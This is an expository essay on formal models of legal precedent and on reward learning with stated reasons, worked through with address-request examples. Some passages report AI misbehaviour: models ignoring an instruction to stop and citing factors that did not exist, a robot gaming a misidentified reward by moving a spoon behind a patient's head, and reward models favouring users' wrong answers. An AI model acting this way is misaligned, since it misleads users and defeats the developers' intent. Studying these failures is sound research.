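In *Argumentation and Judgement Factors*, Ali, Sinha and colleagues (2026) relied almost entirely on a model, GPT-4o-mini, which produced more than 16,000 factors for Indian vehicle insurance disputes. One example is "the stolen vehicle was parked at a safe location", which favours the insured. Human checkers accepted about 90% of the factors in random samples, but the checkers were four of the paper's own authors, who were trained in computer science and not law. Adding relevant factors to the prompt raised the model's accuracy at picking the stronger party from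 71% to 72% in 104 vehicle disputes, or about one more correct answer, and from 60% to 65% in 72 life insurance disputes, or about four more. A list of 16,000 factors is also much harder for a lawyer to read and criticize than a list of 26, so it loses much of what made factors attractive.

### Can they tell which differences matter?

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested how well models argue once they have the factors. The team gave eight models a new trade-secret case and two precedents, all as lists of factors, and asked for HYPO's three-step argument. The models seldom invented factors, and even the worst scored about 90% on the team's accuracy measure when a real argument was available. But they left some factors out, mentioning between 42% and 85% of those in the three cases. These omissions are not necessarily a fault, because a good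 advocate leaves out facts that don't help her.

The results of the last test are more worrying. In 30 sets of cases, neither precedent shared any factor with the new case, and the prompt instructed the models to report this and stop. GPT-4o did this 87% of the time and Llama 3 70B 3% of the time. Three models never did. They wrote an argument anyway, usually from factors that were in the cases but provided no basis for comparing them. One model mentioned the instruction to stop in its reasoning, but its answer cited shared factors that did not exist. HYPO can't make this mistake, since it never retrieves a case that shares no factors with the new one.

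In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested the task of distinguishing a new case from a precedent. In the precedent in one of their examples, a company lost because it had taken no security measures. In the new case, the company also took none and had waived confidentiality, but the employee it is suing knew that the information was confidential. The waiver is a difference but not a distinction, because it makes this company's position even worse than that of the company that lost. The employee's knowledge is a distinction, and a significant one, because it supports the claim that he had notice of confidentiality, and the earlier company had nothing to support that claim.

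The team generated pairs of cases with four factors each and set three tasks, with 253 problems per task. The models had to list all the distinctions between two cases, judge whether a given distinction could be emphasized or downplayed, and find all the significant distinctions in a pair. The prompt included CATO's hierarchy for the last two tasks. A short program applied the rules to produce the correct answers.

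| Model | List distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Scores drop sharply in the last column partly because one wrong distinction makes the whole answer wrong. If a pair had four distinctions and a model judged each as reliably as in the middle column, Qwen3 with reasoning would get about 38% of pairs completely right, close to its actual 34%. GPT-5 would get about 72%, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain its actual 23%. In one problem that the team examined closely, gpt-oss-120b overlooked a path in the hierarchy and so wrongly called a distinction significant.

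The paper's title refers to the finding that models tended to reason longer before wrong answers than before right ones. GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on the single distinctions it misjudged. Harder problems would produce the same pattern, though, and Qwen3 did far worse without reasoning. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The more lasting result is that every model spotted differences perfectly but was worse at working out whether they mattered.

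### What people have to supply

The small program that marked the models' answers made no mistakes about significance because people had already chosen the factors, decided which side each one favours and drawn the hierarchy. For the older programs, people also had to read and code every past case. Language models can now do part of the coding and propose factors, but people still have to decide which factors to include.

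Fungwacharakorn and colleagues point out that new cases can bring factors missing from an existing list. CATO covered the same field of law as HYPO with about four times as many cases, and 12 of its 26 factors had no counterpart among HYPO's dimensions. Most of these 12 concerned ways of getting information, such as deception and reverse engineering.

To run such a program on requests for home addresses, someone would first list the factors that have come up so far. The need to serve legal papers favours helping, and the fact that a person is hiding from the user favours refusing. Suppose a user has to serve papers on a judge who has received death threats. If nobody has listed threats as a factor, the program will treat this case like that of Mr Hale's creditor, and the precedent it finds will favour giving out the address. A reviewer who writes "Refuse, because people have threatened to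 kill her" identifies the missing factor, which a rating of 2 out of 10 would not do.

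## When exactly does a past decision force a new one?

HYPO and CATO could find the best precedents for each side, but neither could determine whether the precedents permitted only one outcome. John Horty, the philosopher who put Lamond's account of precedent into formal logic, worked out when that happens, using factors like CATO's. Horty (2025) develops the theory at book length in *The Logic of Precedent*, but a few definitions are enough to calculate by hand how a single ruling binds later decision-makers.

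### How a ruling ranks reasons

Take requests for someone's home address, and suppose that a developer has settled on eight factors.

| For helping | Against helping |
|---|---|
| p1: the user must serve legal papers on the person | c1: the person has had the address removed from online directories |
| p2: the address is in a public register | c2: the user is in a dispute with the person |
| p3: the person has agreed to be contacted | c3: the person is hiding from the user |
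| p4: the user is a registered process server | c4: somebody has threatened the person |

A fact situation is the set of factors present in a request. Each of the eight factors can be present or absent, so there are $2^8 = 256$ fact situations.

A precedent consists of a fact situation $X$, an outcome, and a reason $R$, which is a set of factors in $X$ that favour that outcome. Suppose Mr Hale's address is in a public register, but he has had it removed from online directories. His creditor's lawsuit counts as a dispute, so the facts are {p1, p2, c1, c2}. The reviewer rules "Help, because the user must serve legal papers", so her reason is {p1}.

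Horty's main idea is that such a ruling reveals a priority. The reviewer helped because of the papers, despite the dispute and the removal from directories, so she must think the papers matter more than those two facts together. The papers must then also outweigh either fact alone, and adding more factors for helping can't make the case for helping weaker. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, give a compact general definition. Write $C$ for the set of all factors against helping. A ruling to help ranks a reason $A$ for refusing below a reason $B$ for helping, written $A \prec B$, whenever

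$$A \subseteq X \cap C \quad \text{and} \quad R \subseteq B.$$

That is, $A$ contains only opposing factors from the precedent, and $B$ contains at least the stated reason. A ruling to refuse creates the same kind of ranking with the sides swapped.

A case base is consistent if its rulings never rank the same two reasons in opposite orders, and later decision-makers must keep it consistent. A past ruling forces a decision to help in a new situation if refusing would make the case base inconsistent, whatever reason the later decision-maker gave for refusing.

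Horty has two versions of this. In the reason model, $R$ is the reason the decision-maker stated. In the result model, $R$ is all the factors on the winning side, here {p1, p2}, regardless of the stated reason. A past decision therefore binds under the result model only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one.

### Sixteen situations or thirty-two

Suppose a later reviewer wants to refuse a request with facts $Y$. She needs a reason $S$, made up of factors against helping that are present in $Y$, and her ruling will rank every reason for helping in $Y$ below $S$. If $Y$ contains $R$, she is therefore ranking $R$ below $S$. The first ruling already ranked $S$ below $R$ if every factor in $S$ was present in Mr Hale's case. Her only way out is to include in $S$ an opposing factor that was not. The first ruling therefore forces help exactly when

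$$R \subseteq Y \quad \text{and} \quad Y \cap C \subseteq X \cap C.$$

In the result model, this means that p1 and p2 must be present and c3 and c4 absent. The other four factors can each be present or absent, which gives $2^4 = 16$ situations. In the reason model, only p1 must be present, and c3 and c4 must still be absent. The other five factors can each be present or absent, which gives $2^5 = 32$ situations.

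Listing the combinations confirms both counts. Eight sets of factors for helping contain p1: p1 alone, three pairs, three triples and the full set of four. Each can occur with neither c1 nor c2, with c1 only, with c2 only or with both, which gives $8 \times 4 = 32$ situations. Four of the eight sets also contain p2, which gives $4 \times 4 = 16$. Eight of the 32 situations and four of the 16 were never in doubt, because they contain nothing against helping.

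The extra situations include requests that a reviewer would actually meet:

| New request | Facts | Bare ruling | Ruling with reason p1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process server has papers for a person listed in the register | p1, p2, p4, c1 | help | help |
| A landlord must serve an eviction notice on a tenant who has moved | p1, c2 | open | help |
| Someone wants to surprise an old school friend | p2, c1 | open | open |
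| A man must serve papers on a former partner who is hiding from him | p1, c2, c3 | open | open |

"Open" means that the later reviewer may decide either way.

With $n$ possible factors for helping, the number of situations in which one ruling forces help is

$$2^{\,n-|R|} \times 2^{\,|X \cap C|},$$

where the bars count the factors in a set. The narrower the reason, in the sense of naming fewer factors, the more cases the ruling binds, and each factor left out doubles the number. So does each opposing factor that the ruling overcame. If the reviewer had helped because of the papers in a case with all four opposing factors, she would have settled $8 \times 16 = 128$ situations, half of the total. The same reason in an easy case with only c1 on the other side would have settled 16.

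In this logic, giving a reason for a ruling has exactly the same effect as ruling the same way, without a reason, on a harder case. Suppose Mr Hale's address had not been in the register, so that the facts were {p1, c1, c2}, and the reviewer had ruled "Help" without giving a reason. The result model would then force help in the same 32 situations. Liu and colleagues use this equivalence to translate precedents into constraints on a classifier, meaning any procedure that assigns outcomes to fact situations. They prove that a case base is consistent if and only if some classifier obeys all the translated rulings and never switches its outcome away from a side when that side's case gets stronger.

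So a stated reason lets the reviewer decide a harder case that nobody has brought to her. But the logic captures little of that reason. The set {p1} records that the papers were enough but not why they matter, so nobody can use it to judge whether delivering a wedding invitation is at all like serving a summons.

### A mistaken reason binds too

The reviewer may state the wrong reason. Perhaps helping was justified because anyone could look up the address in the register, but she gave the papers as her reason because the lawsuit was the most vivid part of the request. Her ruling on Mr Hale is still right, but it now forces help in 16 situations where the user has papers and the address is not in the register. Nothing counts against helping in 4 of these, but help could be wrong in the other 12, which include the landlord's request. Her ruling also doesn't settle the 16 situations that the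 correct reason would have covered, where the address is in the register and the user has no papers.

A bare ruling would have avoided these mistakes. The result model forces help only in the 16 situations that contain both p1 and p2, and those are the situations in which the ruling would force help whichever of the two she had in mind. But the model also leaves the landlord's case open, even if her reason was correct.

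An error in the reason is also harder to notice than an error in the outcome. A checker who asks only whether the assistant should have helped Mr Hale's creditor will agree that it should. To find the mistake, the checker has to test the reason on other cases, such as one with no register entry, and ask whether the papers would still be enough.

A reviewer can keep a reason from binding too many cases by naming more factors in it. "Help, because the user must serve legal papers and the address is already public" binds no more cases than the ruling would without a reason. If she thinks either fact would have been enough by itself, she can record them as two separate reasons. Together these force help in 48 situations, which is 32 for each reason minus the 16 that both cover. In ordinary English, a reason that joins the two facts with "and" could mean either of these things, so it could settle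 16 cases or 48.

### Why a later reviewer may distinguish

The case of the man looking for his former partner shows how distinguishing works. Its facts are {p1, c2, c3}, and the precedent leaves the outcome open. The reviewer may refuse because the former partner is in hiding (c3), which ranks {p1} below {c3}. This doesn't conflict with the earlier ruling, which ranked {c1, c2} below {p1} but involved nobody in hiding. However, she may not refuse because of the dispute (c2) alone, since that would rank {p1} below {c2}, the reverse of what the earlier ruling established.

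Her refusal then becomes a precedent too. It forces refusal whenever the person is hiding and nothing favors helping except, possibly, the need to serve papers. That covers another $2^3 \times 2 = 16$ situations that the first ruling had not settled.

This makes precise the requirement in Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that later courts treat the earlier decision as correct. Starting from rules leads to the same result. Suppose the first ruling had laid down the rule "Help if the user must serve legal papers." Raz placed two limits on amending a precedent's rule: the reviewer may only narrow it, and the narrowed rule must still give the right result for Mr Hale. "Help if the user must serve legal papers, unless the person is hiding from the user" meets both limits. "Help if the person has agreed to be contacted" fails the first, because it covers requests that the original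 rule did not. "Help if the user must serve legal papers and the person has agreed to be contacted" is narrower but fails the second, because Mr Hale had not agreed to be contacted.

Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that two apparently different models of constraint are equivalent. In his book, he shows that the reason model permits the same decisions as rules amended within Raz's limits. On Horty's account, these limits follow from judges respecting each other's rankings of reasons. Without that explanation, the limits look arbitrary, since a judge who may improve a rule might as well improve it in any way she likes. He prefers to describe courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, with each court adding a little as cases reach it.

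A reviewer can still distinguish a precedent on flimsy grounds, however. Under Raz's limits alone, a judge could exempt paintings from the ruling on trust property. Horty's model prevents this only because nobody would list "the property is a painting" as a factor in the recipient's favour. Once a factor is on the list, even a weak one is enough to free a later reviewer from the precedent. Of the 128 situations in which the user has papers to serve, 96 contain c3 or c4, and the first ruling leaves all of them open. If the developer added "the user made a spelling mistake" as a ninth factor because it might hint at fraud, a reviewer could depart from the precedent whenever a request contained a typing error.

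The logic also doesn't settle what the reason was. If a later reviewer is allowed to say that the first one must have relied on the register as well as the papers, the reason becomes {p1, p2}, and the ruling again binds only 16 cases. The extra constraint in the reason model depends on later decision-makers accepting the stated reason as written. A developer could require this of reviewers more easily than a legal system could require it of judges.

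### Facts that come in degrees

Many relevant facts vary by degree. An address might appear on no public website, on one or on thirty, and the more widely available it is, the less harm the assistant does by repeating it. HYPO's dimensions were designed for facts like this, but Horty showed in *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes* (2019) that they cause a surprising problem when decisions include stated reasons.

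Suppose Mr Hale's address appears on three websites, and the reviewer helps a user because the user has papers to serve on him. Another user has papers to serve on somebody whose address appears on only two. If "the address is on a public website" is a factor, the second case has it too, and the precedent forces the same decision. Even if the second address were on no website, the stated reason would still force that decision, because the reviewer did not rely on the websites.

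If we replace that factor with the number of websites, a low number favours refusing, so "the address is on at most two websites" is a reason against helping. That reason wasn't available in Mr Hale's case, where the number was three. The first ruling therefore never ranked it below the papers, and a later reviewer may rely on it to refuse. The same argument works for any dimension on which the new case is even slightly weaker. So when the facts are described in this much detail, the precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong on every dimension, whatever reason the first reviewer gave. This is the result model again.

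Few reviewers would accept this. Someone who helps because of the papers presumably means that the exact number of websites doesn't matter. Horty keeps dimensions but refines the priority order among reasons, so that a past decision can again bind more cases under the reason model than under the result model. A cruder solution is to turn the dimension back into a factor by choosing a cut-off, as CATO did with security measures. That restores the effect of the reason, but somebody has to decide before any case comes up how many websites make an address public, and reviewers can't then revise the cut-off by deciding cases.

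Matters of degree cause less trouble when the reviewer's reason includes a threshold. If she writes "Help, because the address is on at least three public websites," then three websites are enough to justify helping. Her reason leaves open whether two would be enough, which she probably doesn't know.

### Rulings that already conflict

The definition of "forced" assumes that the existing case base is consistent, but real ones often aren't. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example about trade secrets. In one case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, even though the product could be reverse-engineered and he had disclosed the secret to outsiders. In another, the plaintiff had taken the same measures and the product could also be reverse-engineered, but he had disclosed nothing and the defendant had deceived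 him. He lost, although both differences made his case stronger than the first plaintiff's. If a third case has all four factors (security measures, reverse-engineerability, disclosure and deception), the first precedent forces a win for the plaintiff and the second forces a loss.

Under the original definition, a single contradiction of this kind makes every future decision impermissible, even on unrelated requests, because no new ruling can make an inconsistent case base consistent. Di Florio and colleagues resolve conflicts by the date of each decision and the rank of the court. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) works out a more general solution that Horty had suggested. Under this solution, a new ruling is permitted as long as it adds no new inconsistency to the case base.

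Her examples concern people who move abroad and ask to change their tax residence. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only one month there. Mrs B had also spent only a month there and had a permanent job, as well as a local bank account. She won because of the job. The rulings conflict because the first ranks the short stay above the job and the second does the reverse.

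Two precedents that contradict each other can still force a decision about a third person. Mr C applies with a job in the new country, but he has spent only a month there and owns a house in his home country. The decision must go against him, because Mr A's case shows that a job isn't enough to overcome a short stay, and Mr C has nothing else in his favour. Mrs B's case doesn't help him, because she didn't have the added obstacle of a house at home.

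Canavotto turns this pattern into a general test. A defeater of a proposed ruling is a precedent that went the other way, where the proposed reason was present but lost to a reason that is also present in the new case. A supporter is a precedent in which the same side won on the proposed reason or part of it, against at least as many opposing factors as the new case has. The rule forbids a proposed ruling only if it has a defeater and no supporter. Mr A's case is a defeater of any ruling for Mr C, and the house prevents Mrs B's case from being a supporter.

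She proves that this rule always permits at least one decision and never requires two opposite ones. The rule is also practical to check. Comparing every possible reason for one side with every possible reason for the other would take $2^{m+n}$ comparisons if the sides have $m$ and $n$ factors, or about 67 million with CATO's 26. With defeaters and supporters, the number of comparisons depends on the number of precedents and is at most 296 for CATO's 148 cases.

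Sometimes both outcomes remain permissible even though each contradicts some precedent. Canavotto suggests preferring a ruling with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This is reasonable for a small set of carefully chosen precedents, but less convincing for thousands of decisions by reviewers, because a common kind of request will produce many near-identical precedents, and their number depends more on what users ask than on which reason is better.

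### Concepts between the facts and the outcome

In Horty's basic model, factors bear directly on the outcome, but judges and reviewers usually reason through concepts in between. If a user must serve legal papers on someone who is hiding from them, a reviewer would first conclude that the person would be at risk, and then ask whether the risk outweighs the user's purpose. CATO had a hierarchy of such concepts, but experts fixed it in advance. Canavotto and Horty's *Reasoning with hierarchies of open-textured predicates* (2023) deals with concepts whose boundaries must be settled by decisions as new cases come up.

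The intermediate step can change which cases a precedent settles. Suppose a reviewer refuses to help the man looking for his former partner, explaining that a person in hiding is at risk and that risk outweighs the need to serve papers. A second reviewer considers a request for the address of someone who has received threats but has agreed to be contacted. She rules that the threats put the person at risk, but allows the request because of the agreement. Then a third user has papers to serve on a judge who has received death threats and has not agreed to be contacted.

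The basic model leaves this case open because neither ruling compared threats with papers. One compared hiding with papers, and the other compared threats with consent. Adding risk as an intermediate concept connects them. The second ruling established that threats put a person at risk, and the first established that risk outweighs papers, so together they force a refusal, even if neither reviewer anticipated the judge's case.

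Mistakes combine in the same way. If the second reviewer was too quick to call an old, vague threat a risk, her error did no harm in her own case, because she helped anyway, but it does harm when someone else's ruling makes risk decisive. A reviewer who states her intermediate conclusions therefore gives later decision-makers more to use, but also has to get more things right. Whether rulings combine also depends on how narrowly reviewers define their concepts. The first reviewer may have meant only the risk that this particular user would attack the person, in which case her ruling doesn't cover threats from someone else and the two rulings don't combine.

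### From case law to machine ethics

Machine ethics tries to build systems that act in ethically acceptable ways. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), describe two familiar approaches. Designers can write the norms by hand, which makes them easy to understand but requires foreseeing every complication, or they can have a system learn from examples, which copes better with complexity but leaves unclear what the system has learned. Hybrid approaches try to get the advantages of both.

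Horty's logic suggests one such hybrid, in which people decide cases as they come up and the system derives an order of priority that anyone can inspect. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues' record of an April 2023 seminar, includes a summary of a talk by Canavotto on joint work with Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit. The summary presents the reason model as a way of acquiring norms piece by piece from many people, and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application.

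An example from Horty's book illustrates how such a robot could work. Two parents, Jo and Jack, agree to treat each other's decisions as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but not finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks to stay up too. He has done his chores but finished neither his dinner nor his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework. If Emma then skips her homework, a robot following both rulings would have to refuse her too, although neither parent has considered that case. If her grandmother is visiting and wants to watch with her, the precedents no longer settle the matter, and the robot could ask a parent and store the answer.

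The most attractive part of this design is that it can recognize an open case. A reward model scores every answer, and the score alone doesn't show whether any reviewer considered a similar case. A system built on the reason model could act alone when the precedents force an outcome and ask for a ruling when they don't. A person or another program would still have to work out which factors are present. For example, a childminder has to judge whether homework is finished, and an assistant usually has only the user's word that there are papers to serve.

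Alcaraz and colleagues came closer to a working system, but with a different logic. They give each reason a numerical weight, which a genetic algorithm estimates from cases with known correct outcomes. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of weights, scores each by how well it reproduces the known outcomes, and repeatedly varies and recombines the better ones. The team uses the resulting weights to judge new cases and has run initial experiments.

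Their scheme also handles facts that change the force of a reason without being reasons themselves. Some strengthen or weaken a reason, while others, called undercutters, cancel its weight. For example, discovering that the court papers are forged would cancel p1. Horty's basic factors don't interact this way, so to handle forged papers the developer would have to redefine p1 as "the user must serve genuine legal papers".

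Weights produce an answer even where the precedents don't determine one. Suppose a simple version adds up the weights on each side, and c1 and c2 each weigh 2. If p1 and p2 each weigh 3, the assistant helps Mr Hale's creditor by 6 to 4. If p1 weighs 5 and p2 weighs 1, it also helps by 6 to 4. But if the same request comes without the register entry (p2), the first set of weights leads to a refusal, by 3 to 4, and the second to help, by 5 to 4. The bare ruling fits both sets, so the next user's answer depends on which weights the algorithm happened to settle on. In the result model, that case would be open.

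Adding weights also assumes that reasons don't interact except through listed modifiers. If p3 outweighs c1 in one case and p4 outweighs c2 in another, simple weights imply that p3 and p4 together outweigh c1 and c2 together. Horty's model leaves this open, which is more cautious and sometimes right, since two mild warning signs may be alarming in combination.

Other machine-ethics systems also learn from verdicts. In GenEth, an earlier program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, experts list the ethically relevant features of a domain and say which action is right in particular dilemmas. The program then derives general principles from their answers. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, Delphi, a neural network trained on moral judgments in ordinary language, handles unfamiliar situations well, but its norms are hard to inspect. Experts don't tell GenEth or the genetic algorithm which feature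 decided a case. Adding that information to a system of weights would not be difficult. "Help, because the user must serve legal papers" would require p1 to outweigh c1 and c2 together, which rules out the first set of weights and keeps the second.

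## Does a stated reason stop a learner from picking up the wrong feature?

Horty's reviewers pick their reasons from a list of factors drawn up beforehand, but a reward model has no such list. Its input is text or, in robotics, a stream of images and positions, and training determines which features of that input raise the score. A stated reason helps such a learner only if it changes which features raise the score.

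Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by scoring redness. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it will then favour the small red one. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner relies on a feature that accompanied the person's choices but did not cause them.

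More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Suppose the reward model gives a box $a$ points for being large and $b$ points for being red. In every training pair, the preferred box is both and the other is neither, so the gap between their scores is $a + b$. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on that sum. When the colours are swapped, the gap becomes $a - b$, which the training data don't determine.

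| Points for size ($a$) | Points for red ($b$) | Chance of preferring large red to small blue | Chance of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

A million such labels would fit all three rows equally well. Which row the learner ends up in depends on other things, such as which feature is easier to detect.

### High test scores and useless robots

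*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) is the first systematic study of the problem. Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
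|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In almost every training run of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score how far back the spoon had moved instead of how close it was to the mouth. The two measures agree when the spoon approaches from the front, but the robot learned to score even higher by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

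The accuracy test missed this because the unseen comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data. Optimization then led the robot into situations where the two features no longer occurred together, so the 98% accuracy was a poor predictor of its behaviour.

When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, the reaching arm did far better. But they knew which inputs were irrelevant. A stated reason might give the learner that information when the developer doesn't have it.

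### Making the preference rest on the reason

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", to some or all of the preference labels. Labels without a reason get ordinary preference training. The method handles the others as follows.

1. A language model whose weights stay fixed turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, which is a direction in a space with many dimensions. It turns a description of the task into another vector, $\theta$.
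2. A second network, the only part that learns, turns each robot run $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ in the same space. The reward for the run is $\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$.
3. The method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

4. The reward splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to $r_{\parallel}$ alone, and adds a penalty of $(r_{\perp}(\tau_A) - r_{\perp}(\tau_B))^2$ if the two runs differ in the other part.

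A further term stops $r_{\parallel}$ from swallowing the whole reward.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose one network represents the preferred run as $(5, 2)$ and the rejected run as $(1, 2)$, and a second represents them as $(1, 5)$ and $(1, 2)$. Both networks give the preferred run 4.6 points and the rejected run 2.2, so ordinary preference training gives them the same loss. However, the whole 2.4-point gap lies along the reason in the first network, and none of it does in the second. ReCouPLe's loss on $r_{\parallel}$ is 0.09 for the first and 0.69 for the second, which also incurs a penalty of 5.76.

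This still doesn't tell the learner what "larger" means. The network that represents the runs starts with no connection between size and the direction for "the cube is larger". If every larger cube were red, the network could encode redness along that direction and still satisfy every term in the loss. The method therefore depends on the same reason appearing in tasks where the accompanying features differ. In the main experiment, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin, so only size explains the preferences in both tasks.

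### What the reasons added

For that experiment, a program generated 1,000 comparisons per task in a simulator, along with the reasons. The test swapped the colours. Reward accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred run higher, so guessing would get 0.5.

| Training | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.830 |
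| Both tasks, no reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Both tasks, reasons as an extra thing to learn | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe | 0.820 | 0.940 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe with a looser penalty | 0.633 | 0.807 |

All of these models scored at least 0.94 when the colours were the same as in training. On the picking task, the fairest comparison is between the models that scored 0.820 and 0.600, since the one that scored 0.540 was trained on only one task.

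Adding the reasons to training barely helped on its own. In the third row, the model also had to learn which run scored higher on "the cube is larger", but that was always the preferred run, so the model could use colour to predict both. The gain came from forcing the preference to depend on the reason. Without the penalty on $r_{\perp}$, average accuracy on the swapped tests fell from 0.872 to 0.726.

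That penalty treats "because the cube is larger" as "only because the cube is larger", since it requires everything else about the two runs to be worth the same. This assumption was true of the cubes, but it is often false. The looser version lets other differences count as long as the stated reason counts for more. It did better in another experiment, where the reasons varied, the runs differed in several relevant ways, and background colour was the misleading feature. It scored 0.793 and 0.900 on two pushing tasks, compared with 0.713 and 0.760 for the strict version and 0.367 and 0.227 for training without reasons. To choose between the two versions, a developer would have to know whether reviewers meant the stated reason as the only reason or the main one.

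The wording of the reasons mattered less. With 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on the picking task rose from 0.820 to 0.867. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy was still 0.783. Reasons also reduced the amount of data needed, since 200 comparisons per task with reasons gave 0.733, while 2,000 without reasons gave 0.693.

How much reasons helped depended on the number of tasks and the form of the input. When the network received each cube's size and colour as numbers, most of the improvement came from having a greater variety of tasks. With four tasks instead of two, adding reasons raised average accuracy on the swapped tests only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.878. When the network had to learn from camera images, reasons raised the four-task average from 0.705 to 0.985.

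Hwang and colleagues also tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. They trained the reward model on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested it on lifting the object with no wall. Reward accuracy rose from 0.547 to 0.663, and robots trained on the resulting rewards succeeded up to twice as often. The reward model is still unreliable, since it ranks about a third of the pairs wrongly.

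Suppose a reviewer had predicted with 90% confidence, for every swapped pair in the picking task, that the reward model would favour the larger cube. Based on the reported accuracies, her Brier score would have been 0.15 with ReCouPLe and 0.33 without reasons, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. The accuracies are averages over three training runs, with no measure of spread, so they don't show how often separately trained models would disagree about the same pair.

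A different method reaches a similar result by telling the learner what to ignore. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to carry a mug, using demonstrations accompanied by instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marked which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant to each instruction. Training then added random noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalized the reward model if its score changed. A reward model that simply received the instruction as an extra input still relied on irrelevant details, and on average it needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the one trained with this penalty.

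Here the language model links the word "laptop" to the laptop's position, whereas ReCouPLe has to learn that link from variation between tasks. The language model can get the link wrong, though. Erasing the inputs it marked as irrelevant worked badly because some of them mattered, but the noise penalty tolerated such mistakes. Vague instructions were harder to interpret. A program generated incomplete ones, such as "Stay away", which leaves out what to stay away from, and the system guessed the missing part by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. It recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time.

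### Choosing which feature the learner follows

In the cube experiments, the forecast behaviour was also the correct behaviour, so a reward model that became more accurate also became more predictable. An older experiment, done in 2021 and reported in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022), separates the two. A simulated agent earned a reward for picking the odd one out from a group of objects. During training, the odd object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The training rewards gave the agent no reason to prefer any of the three.

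The researchers trained some agents with no explanations and others to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the features. Agents without explanations tended to go by colour. The others followed the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was. Only the explanations differed, so anyone who knew which ones an agent had learned to predict could tell which object it would probably choose. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that reasons make generalization predictable, although each condition had only three runs.

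Extra information alone doesn't seem to account for the effect. In the basic version of the task, agents that also had to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, still did poorly without explanations. Explanations unrelated to the scene didn't help, and neither did relevant explanations that the agent only received as input, probably because it could ignore them.

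Predicting the explanation worked here, while a similar addition barely helped with the cubes, probably because these explanations named particular shapes or textures, which changed from one episode to the next. An agent couldn't predict them from colour, so it had to learn to see the named feature. It also needed a great many repetitions. The agents started with no knowledge of language, and a program wrote all their explanations, so the result doesn't show that a learner can pick up the right feature from a reason given once.

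*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with agents that only imitated an expert and never acted during training. These agents also followed whichever feature their explanations had mentioned. This matters for language models because they learn mostly by imitating text.

The team also gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a written version of a harder task, in which it had to experiment to find out which feature counted. Its prompt contained four worked examples, and one of the three features (colour, shape or texture) never counted in any of them. The model could handle that missing feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Four examples may have been enough because the model already knew what the words for all three features meant. But the explanations were only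 in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether training on them would have a lasting effect.

### What language reward models pick up instead

Reward models for language also pick up the wrong features. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, the model favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

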